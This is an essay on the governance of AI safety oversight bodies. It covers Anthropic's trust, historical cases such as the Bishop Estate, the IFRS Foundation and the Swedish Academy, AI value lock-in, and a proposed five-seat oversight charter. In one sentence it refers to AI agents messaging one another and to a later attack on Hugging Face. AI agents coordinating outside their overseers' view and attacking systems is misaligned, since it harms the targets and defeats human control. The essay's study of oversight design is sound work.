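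How well the trust can resist a united group of founders and employees depends on what vote is required to override it. In 2023, the lawyers wrote the same amendment process into the company's charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the company and the trust. Anyone can now check the current terms, because Anthropic filed its charter documents with the S-1 and, according to Rijo, the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

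### What was secret, and what still is

Until then, secrecy was one of the strongest complaints against the trust. In early October 2026, loops could find no override in the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. The power to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. loops also suspected that an unpublished voting agreement might limit the trust's choice of directors.

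On 22 October, Bilanz was still calling the trust "opaque". Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, which answers the main complaint, but for three years it had cited the trust as a safeguard without letting outsiders read its rules.

Large parts of Anthropic's commercial contracts are still redacted, including the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. These terms matter for the trust's independence because a supplier without a vote can still pressure a company that needs its money or chips. Zinner rightly adds that suppliers having such contractual rights does not show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

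The trust also has no duty to publish its own reports, according to loops, so outsiders cannot tell what advice it has given, what information it has requested or whether the company has ever refused. *Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report*, in which the company assesses its own progress, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. A list of the trust's requests and the company's responses would be more useful for judging the trust's independence.

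### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the trust since September 2023. Of the first five, only Neil Buddy Shah remained by October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | What the departure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | September 2023 | Still serving | – |
| Jason Matheny | National security research; head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work | Ordinary turnover |
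| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | September 2023 | April 2024, for a US government post in AI safety | Ordinary turnover |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | September 2023 | Between June 2025 and October 2026 | Probably ordinary turnover |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | Between June 2025 and October 2026 | Probably ordinary turnover |
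| Richard Fontaine | National security; head of a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, for an executive post at Anthropic | Possible sign of capture |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; Harvard professor | October 2026 | Still serving | – |

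From April 2024 to June 2025, two of the five seats were empty, so three trustees were responsible for choosing two directors, Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Two votes would have been a majority. When the trustees chose Stubbs in October 2026, they filled only one of two vacancies. Short terms and demanding day jobs make some turnover unavoidable, but a body this small should not leave seats empty for long, especially if it may have to act in an emergency.

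The trustees have made four appointments in about three years, a much faster rate than in the earlier example, where five members served ten years each. At this pace, a board split 3–2 whose newcomers each copied a random colleague would reach full agreement in about nine years on average, instead of 23. The comparison is very rough, because nobody knows how today's trustees divide on any question. Still, if trustees keep leaving this quickly, the founding purpose will have to be passed on many more times, and Shah is the only current trustee who can explain from experience what the original group thought its job was.

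### Does the new membership show drift?

The first trustees came mostly from charities and research organisations, and several had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The four who have joined since are the head of a think tank, a former state supreme court justice, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who was once Harvard's dean of science.

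By this measure the trust has become less insular, but its newer members are mostly senior figures from American public life and may share assumptions of their own.

The trust has had no specialist in AI safety research since Christiano left in April 2024, though Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

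The directors the Trust has chosen are better evidence for that view than the trustees' biographies. They are Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, and neither made his career in AI. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, since drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they can sell it.

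Anthropic (2026) defends the mixture by citing the trustees' expertise "across a wide range of areas". Daniela Amodei praised Bernanke's judgement about economic disruption. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), she praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. These qualities are useful for picking directors, but trustees who cannot judge a technical safety claim themselves will depend on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic or its competitors.

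This is not yet drift, because the written purpose is unchanged and the trust has made too few decisions to show a pattern. It would look more like drift if the trustees filled the empty seat and the next few vacancies without appointing anyone who could challenge the company's researchers on technical grounds.

### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure is harder to dismiss as ordinary turnover. He joined the trust in January 2026 to help oversee Anthropic's leaders, then left in August to become one of them, as the company's first chief global affairs officer.

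No evidence has emerged that he favoured Anthropic as a trustee, and the company had an obvious use for a former judge with experience of international affairs. One move cannot show that the whole trust is captured. But the prospect of a future job is one of the routes to capture described earlier. The rule that trustees hold no equity does not remove that prospect, because a trustee with no financial interest in Anthropic can still hope to work there later.

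The trustees who stayed also now know that the company sometimes hires from the trust, and they have to supervise a former colleague. If a second trustee took a job at Anthropic, Cuéllar's case would be much harder to regard as an exception.

### Critics who want opposite things

Some critics think the trust is too weak to restrain Anthropic. Kahn reports a different complaint, that the trust and the founders' special share together give public stockholders little say over the company's direction. Anthropic would presumably accept that description, since it designed the arrangement to insulate its directors from financial pressure. Investors also knew the terms before they bought.

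Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and Stokel-Walker raises the difficult question of who could refuse when commercial and safety interests conflict. On paper, the trust could refuse by replacing directors. In practice, it would need trustees who learned of the problem in time, a full set of directors willing to act, and founders and employees who did not join together to overrule it.

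Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment, and its lawyers called it a modest one, so it is unfair to fault the trust for not being a finished solution in 2023. But the announcement did not specify what would count as failure, and trustees who never oppose management could be either satisfied or ineffective. A dated record of the trustees' requests and the company's responses would help outsiders tell which.

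## Which rules could keep an AI safety body to its purpose for decades?

Founders who don't trust a body to choose its own members can give that choice to someone else. Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess who died in 1884, left her land to support schools and asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill any vacancy among the five trustees. Her estate, which supports Kamehameha Schools, was worth about $11.2 billion in 2023. In the 1990s, trustees chosen by the justices nearly lost the estate its tax exemption, even though few appointers seem more trustworthy than senior judges.

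### Judges who chose the trustees

The justices said they picked trustees as private individuals, not as a court. Five prominent Hawaii residents, including a federal judge, called this "a dodge" in the Star-Bulletin essay (1997) that started the estate's public crisis.

The deeper problem was that the trustees and the people who appointed them belonged to the same political circle. Legislative leaders, the governor and the chief justice picked the commission that screened candidates for judge. The governor appointed justices from the commission's lists, and the justices appointed the trustees. ICNL's *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* notes that recent trustees had included a speaker of the house, a president of the senate and a chief justice. The Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006) reports that before one vacancy, many people suspected the justices wanted to appoint John Waihee,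 the governor who had appointed them all. Trustees earned more than $800,000 a year, so a seat was a lucrative reward for an ally.

Oswald Stender, the only trustee with experience like a chief executive's, got his seat because the justices could not agree on anyone else. He later sued to remove a fellow trustee. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the models in which rival camps hold each other's candidates to a higher standard.

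Removing the trustees took a newspaper essay, the state attorney general and the federal tax authority. The attorney general had the right to sue, but a court let the trustees withhold documents by claiming attorney-client privilege, according to the website for the book Broken Trust. In 1999 the state senate refused to confirm the attorney general, Margery Bronster, for another term. By the end of that year all five trustees had resigned or permanently lost their posts.

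Most of the justices had already given up choosing trustees, so a probate court took over. *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (Circuit Court of the First Circuit, State of Hawaiʻi, 2025) describes the selection process. A court-appointed lawyer finds at least seven people for a screening committee. The committee advertises the post, interviews candidates, names three finalists and invites the public to comment. A judge then makes further inquiries and picks one. Trustees serve five years and may ask the court for five more. The court has refused such a request at least once.

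In 2022 the sitting trustees asked for a review of the process and wanted fifteen-year terms, which the court refused. It also kept sitting trustees and the schools' chief executive off the screening committee, because the princess's will gave them no part in choosing successors.

The procedure is slow. Civil Beat's *Kamehameha Schools Is Struggling To Replace An Outgoing Trustee* (2021) describes a committee that had to restart its search, and the court has since doubled the notice of a vacancy from six months to a year. The procedure also has not ended every argument, as *Making it all pono a work in progress* (King, 2007) still listed trustee selection among the estate's controversies.

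Judges choose the trustees under both the old and new systems, so the lesson has to be more specific than "use an outside appointer". Under the new system, different people screen the candidates and choose the trustees, outsiders can see who those people are, and it is harder to give someone a trusteeship as a favour. The estate has avoided a comparable scandal since, though memory of the last one may be part of the reason.

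An AI safety body could also divide its seats among several appointers. The foundation that now houses the international standard-setters for auditing and accountants' ethics does roughly this. IFAC, the accountants' federation, and two public-interest bodies together appoint its trustees to one-year terms. This helps only if the appointers are independent of one another, a condition that failed in Hawaii.

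### A monitor over the people who choose themselves

The IFRS Foundation let its trustees keep choosing their own successors but made their choices subject to a veto. The Foundation oversees the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules companies use in more than 140 jurisdictions. Until 2009 the trustees made these choices alone and, as Hamilton (2008) pointed out, reported to no public authority. European accounting and banking bodies told the Foundation's chairman that self-appointment was "no longer sustainable", according to Accountancy Age's *Regulators call for end to self-appointed trustees*.

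The IASC Foundation's *Trustees enhance public accountability through new Monitoring Board* (2009), issued under the organisation's old name, includes the agreement that followed. The trustees still run each search and propose one candidate per seat, with reasons. The Monitoring Board, made up of securities regulators and the European Commission, can suggest names, and every appointment needs its approval. The board also gets a written report each year. It cannot write standards, but it can refer an accounting problem to the standard-setters, who must explain why if they decline to act.

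This division is neat because the authorities influence who sits on the body without directing its decisions. But either side can cancel the agreement on 60 days' notice, which is an obvious weakness.

The Monitoring Board's power of approval has not made the IFRS Foundation much less of an insiders' institution. In August 2026 the board approved Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, as chair of the 22 trustees (IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board, 2026). He had been a trustee since 2023 and had led their committee on standard-setting (IFRS Foundation, 2026). That experience may well be the best preparation for the job. But the monitors and the people they approve come from much the same profession, so the veto is more likely to stop an unsuitable candidate than a mistake that both groups share. Public approvals also don't show how often the trustees avoided proposing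 someone they expected the monitors to reject.

A monitor may have its own agenda too. In September 2025 Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that the commission might reconsider letting foreign companies use the international standards in America without converting their results to US standards. Thomson Reuters reported that he was worried about funding for the accounting board now that the Foundation also ran a board for sustainability reporting, a subject the Trump administration dislikes. Although the commission sits on the Monitoring Board, which can veto trustees, Atkins's leverage came from the commission's control of access to the American market.

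It is hard to say whether that was a correction or a response to pressure. In *Outlook 2026*, Lugo (2026) describes a real shortage of money and growing concern that sustainability work was distracting the Foundation from accounting. Defenders of its original purpose and opponents of sustainability rules could want the same thing for different reasons.

### Votes, terms and empty seats

A supermajority rule stops a narrow majority from filling every seat, but it can also leave seats empty. Members of the eighteen-seat Swedish Academy, which awards the Nobel Prize in Literature, used to hold their seats for life. DW's *How #MeToo is dividing the Nobel literature academy* reports that the Academy's spokesperson, Sara Danius, said the lifetime chair was meant to give members a sense of security. Members could stop attending but not resign, so nobody could replace them. Kerstin Ekman, for example,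 had stayed away since 1989.

In 2018 the Swedish Academy split over sexual-assault allegations against the husband of one of its members, the poet Katarina Frostenson. The Library of Congress (2018) also describes a conflict of interest, because the academy had given money to a company the couple owned. Several members stopped taking part, and by early May only ten were active. The academy needed twelve active members to elect a new one, so it could not elect anyone (The Local, *Swedish Academy members granted leave after scandal*, 2018).

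The ten members still willing to take part therefore could not repair the academy themselves. The academy postponed that year's prize, and the king, its patron, changed the statutes so that members could resign and be replaced. He feared that inactivity was "seriously risking" the academy's work (Associated Press, 2018). Some members who had walked out returned to vote, and elections resumed that autumn.

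The academy required a fixed number of votes but had no way to vacate a seat. Requiring votes from a set share of current members, and declaring a seat vacant after six months' absence, would avoid this problem. The need for agreement can still leave seats empty, as the Atlanta Fed's search showed. Judging by the earlier models, requiring much more than an ordinary majority is rarely worth the trouble on a small board.

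A fixed term could have removed Fazio from the Bank of Italy without a vote. Whether a term is renewable matters nearly as much as its length. A single, nonrenewable term protects dissenters better than Anthropic's renewable one-year terms, but it removes people just as they have learned the job.

Staggered terms prevent sudden capture, but they cannot stop a patient faction from taking over gradually. Southern Baptist moderates had years of warning and still lost control of every seminary.

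### Lawsuits, inspectors, money and publicity

Attorneys general have been the main legal check on many of the American bodies described so far, but they can agree with the trustees, lose interest or lose office. A charter could also let named outsiders sue, such as a university, a consumer group or a group of the company's former employees. Hawaii shows that they would also need a right to documents. Opponents would sometimes misuse the right to sue, and a person with the money to sue may own a rival company, as Elon Musk did when he sued OpenAI. Nuisance suits would be less attractive if the court could order only disclosure or compliance, not damages.

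Inspection can find a problem before anyone has grounds to sue. Hawaii's courts had long appointed lawyers to review the Bishop Estate's accounts, yet the crisis became public only in 1997, when one of them, Colbert Matsumoto, wrote a scathing report. An annual inspection evidently achieves little if the inspector is reluctant to cause trouble. Inspections of monasteries, known as visitations, had the same problem because inspectors overlooked practices they shared. The IFRS Foundation's Monitoring Board has at least arranged to review its own members against set criteria every three years, according to the foundation.

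A body that cannot pay for its own experts will end up relying on those of the company it oversees. The accounting trustees recognised this in 2009, when they wanted funding to be open-ended and free of conditions that would compromise their independence. They didn't get enough such funding, and Lugo reports that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions using the standards contribute and that both standard-setting boards are shrinking from 14 members to 10. Donors have also used money to press for changes. IPE reported that when the European Union was supplying 17 per cent of the Foundation's budget, the European Commission promised to ask whether the Foundation's structure was still appropriate.

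An endowment would solve more of the problem. Forty staff at $500,000 each cost $20 million a year, which a $500 million fund could supply by paying out 4 per cent annually. Such a fund would equal about 0.3 per cent of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. The money should not be in the company's shares, or the body would grow richer whenever it approved a profitable product. However, an endowed body can carry on for decades after it has stopped being useful.

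Publishing rules and decisions makes the other safeguards easier to use. It has few drawbacks, though members may become reluctant to abandon positions they have defended in public, and some safety findings would help attackers if they were released immediately. Requiring publication within a year, rather than at once, would remove most of that risk. Even a fairly open institution tends to keep its awkward decisions private. The IFRS Foundation, for example, did not explain why it declined to reappoint the chair of its accounting board, saying that such appointments are confidential.

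A ban on later employment by the company has the least direct evidence behind it, and nobody seems to have tested one on a self-perpetuating board. The case for it is that the prospect of a job gives members a reason to please the company, and the example is the Anthropic trustee who became an executive. A three-year ban would cost candidates substantial income, so the body would probably have to pay former members during that time.

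### What is different about AI

Accounting standards change over years, and the people who oversee them can be replaced just as slowly. But the attack on Hugging Face came within three months of the OpenAI agents' first messages to one another, which is less time than Hawaii now allows for a trustee search. Well-chosen members can deal with an emergency like that only if they already have the power to order a pause and staff who can see when one is needed.

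The company also controls most of the evidence. Anyone can read a published accounting standard and object to it, but only people with access to an AI developer's internal systems know how a model behaved in testing. A safety body therefore needs direct access to test results and logs, and the right to question employees without managers present.

Large fortunes attract people who want board seats for reasons other than the organization's purpose. The Bishop Estate's wealth drew in much of Hawaii's political class, and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings are worth about fifteen times as much. Members of a separate oversight body would not have to control such a fortune, but their decisions could change the value of one.

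Experts are also scarce. Paul Christiano has served on Anthropic's trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps transfer experience between the two overseers but makes them less independent of each other. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a body without a technical specialist, and Anthropic's trust currently has none. It would be better to reserve one or two seats for specialists and pay them enough to give up their conflicting interests.

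Governments have stronger reasons to want control of AI than of accounting, because AI matters for military power and surveillance. They are also the only outsiders able to make a large company obey. A safety body with members from several countries would be harder for any one government to capture, but rival governments might not let it see anything sensitive.

### AI that could preserve a mistake

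Everything so far has assumed that institutions forget, quarrel and replace their members. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove these sources of change. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they make three claims:

- An institution could store a detailed account of its values, perhaps as an AI system able to judge new cases, and copy it without errors for as long as it liked.
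- It could then staff itself with AI systems that faithfully pursue those values.
- If most of the world's military and economic powers backed it, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. The argument is that the usual causes of change would be absent, because AI staff would not grow old or join a coup and a dominant institution would have no foreign enemies.

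Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the chance that AI systems could drift as they learn, and suggest ways to prevent it. The institution could restart an early copy and ask it to check the judgement of a more experienced one. It could brief several copies separately, giving them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. As an extreme measure, it could avoid arguments that tend to change its systems' minds.

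A majority vote among copies of an AI adviser guards against independent mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose five copies each misread the founding deed in 1 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent. Three or more would be wrong together in only about one case in 100,000. But if the founders made a mistake in the deed or trained the adviser badly, all five copies will repeat the error every time, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

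The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything could be so stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to a related argument in a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and that software "consistently rots". He also thinks that a central power strong enough to prevent bad lock-in could itself cause it. Finnveden and colleagues can answer the first point, since firms cannot restart their founders and consult them. They have less of an answer to the point about a central power, although they discuss institutions that stay fixed except through a few approved routes for change, such as democratic votes.

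Supporters acknowledge the gaps. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing information. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill is more confident. His *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, lists AI-enforced institutions among developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects.

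A company's safety body would have no army, so the million-year version hardly applies to it, but a smaller version does. Trustees could train an AI adviser on the founders' papers and come to treat its answers as final. This would protect the purpose from the slow copying errors seen in the laboratory experiments, but it would also make a bad clause nearly impossible to question. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one, because those in power can use the time to secure more power. An AI would be safest as one adviser among several, with no vote and no power over amendments.

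### Proposals for bodies that expire

MacAskill proposes that new institutions expire unless renewed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests a term of perhaps 20 years for major laws and institutions, possibly including the governance of any national or international project to build AGI. A body could instead need fresh approval after AI systems had done a set amount of computation. This would help renewal keep up with fast technological change, since 20 years might contain several revolutions.

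His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join.

In the same essay, MacAskill favours an international AGI project, or a national one with power widely distributed, because whoever controls the most advanced AI could gain powers like those of a world government. He also recommends that other democracies build up their part of the chip supply chain, so that a dominant project would need something they control. OpenAI's directors lacked this kind of leverage in 2023. MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided.

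If a safety body has to be renewed, a government or company that dislikes it could let it lapse or demand concessions for keeping it. Intelsat faced less of this risk because its members all wanted satellites, whereas an AI company may not want to be overseen.

### A five-seat body over 30 years

Suppose a charter creates a five-member body to oversee one AI company. Members serve a single five-year term, but the founders serve terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so one seat falls vacant every year. Over 30 years the body makes 30 appointments and needs 35 people, including the founders.

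The sitting members choose who fills three of the five seats, and a candidate for one of those seats needs votes from three of the four remaining members. A scientific academy chooses who fills the fourth seat, and a panel of retired judges chooses who fills the fifth. A monitor made up of public authorities from several countries can reject up to two candidates for any seat if it gives written reasons, but it cannot reject a third.

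On a purely co-opted board where a simple majority of all five members fills each vacancy, three allies could hold every seat within five years. Under this charter, when one of three allies in the co-opted seats leaves, the other two need the vote of a member appointed by an outsider to choose a replacement. The two outside appointees likewise need a co-opted member's vote. If a government gained control of both appointers, it would need to win over only one co-opted member to fill the next co-opted seat, unless that member was the one leaving. The monitor's veto is meant for that case, but it would not help if the same government dominated the monitor.

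When the four remaining members choose a replacement, a divided body is likely to split two against two. The departing member could stay for up to six months while the others negotiate. If they still disagree, each pair would name one candidate and the monitor would choose between them, which gives both pairs an incentive to propose somebody reasonable. Without such a rule, searches that took six months each would leave the body one member short half the time.

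Outside appointments to two of five seats can pull the whole body towards the appointers' preferences. Suppose all five members start as "keepers" of the founding purpose, as in the earlier model, and each co-opted newcomer copies a random colleague. If the body filled all its own seats, every member would always be a keeper. If the academy and the judges instead fill the second and fourth seats to fall vacant, and pick a keeper only half the time, the chance that a co-opted newcomer is a keeper falls to 72 per cent in year five, 56 per cent in year ten and 52 per cent in year fifteen.

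Outside appointers prevent lock-in but put the body's purpose at some risk, which depends largely on whether they care about that purpose. The charter could require appointers to explain in writing how each choice serves the purpose, and let the monitor reject a candidate who openly opposes it.

In an emergency, any two members could order the company to pause a release or a test for 30 days. The order would lapse unless three members confirmed it. Some pauses would be expensive mistakes, but the 30-day limit would reduce the damage.

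The members could change the body's methods by simple majority. Changing its purpose would require four votes out of five, the monitor's consent, and a second vote two years later, when two of the five members would be new. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement for changing its trust, these rules would give the company's founders, employees and stockholders no power to override the body.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it makes harder to correct |
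|---|---|---|
| Three of four votes for co-opted seats | Three allies filling every seat | A quarrel that leaves a seat empty |
| Single, staggered five-year terms | Entrenched members and sudden takeovers | Mistakes that only long-serving members would recognise |
| Two outside appointers | A board that becomes uniform by copying itself | Drift among the appointers |
| Monitor's veto | A plainly unsuitable choice | The exclusion of good candidates whom governments dislike |
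| Outsiders' right to sue | Quiet neglect of the purpose | Outdated methods, if opponents tie up every change in court |
| Inspection by outside engineers | Reliance on the company's account | Blind spots that the whole profession shares |
| Endowment and permanent staff | Threats to cut the budget | A body that has outlived its use |
| Publication within a year | Secret concessions | Positions that members have defended in public |
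| Three-year employment ban | Leniency towards a future employer | A shortage of technical experts |
| Two votes to change the purpose | One majority rewriting the deed | An error in the deed itself |
| Review every ten years | Permanent lock-in | The loss of a good rule that opponents bargained away |

One member leaves each year and the employment ban lasts three years, so if the body pays former members throughout the ban, it will normally pay eight people for the work of five. That seems a reasonable expense for a body with an endowment. Finding 35 suitable people is probably harder than paying for the ban, and the charter might have to let the monitor grant second terms if there were too few candidates.

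The reviews in years 10, 20 and 30 need a rule for what happens if nobody agrees. The company could end the body by stalling if the default were to let it lapse, and the review would be a formality if nothing changed. A better default would keep the body's powers in place and have the academy and the judges replace all five members within a year, choosing at least two people with technical expertise. The sitting members would then have a good reason to negotiate, and the company would gain nothing by refusing to. The drawback is that nobody on the body would have much experience of the job during the year when its future was being debated.
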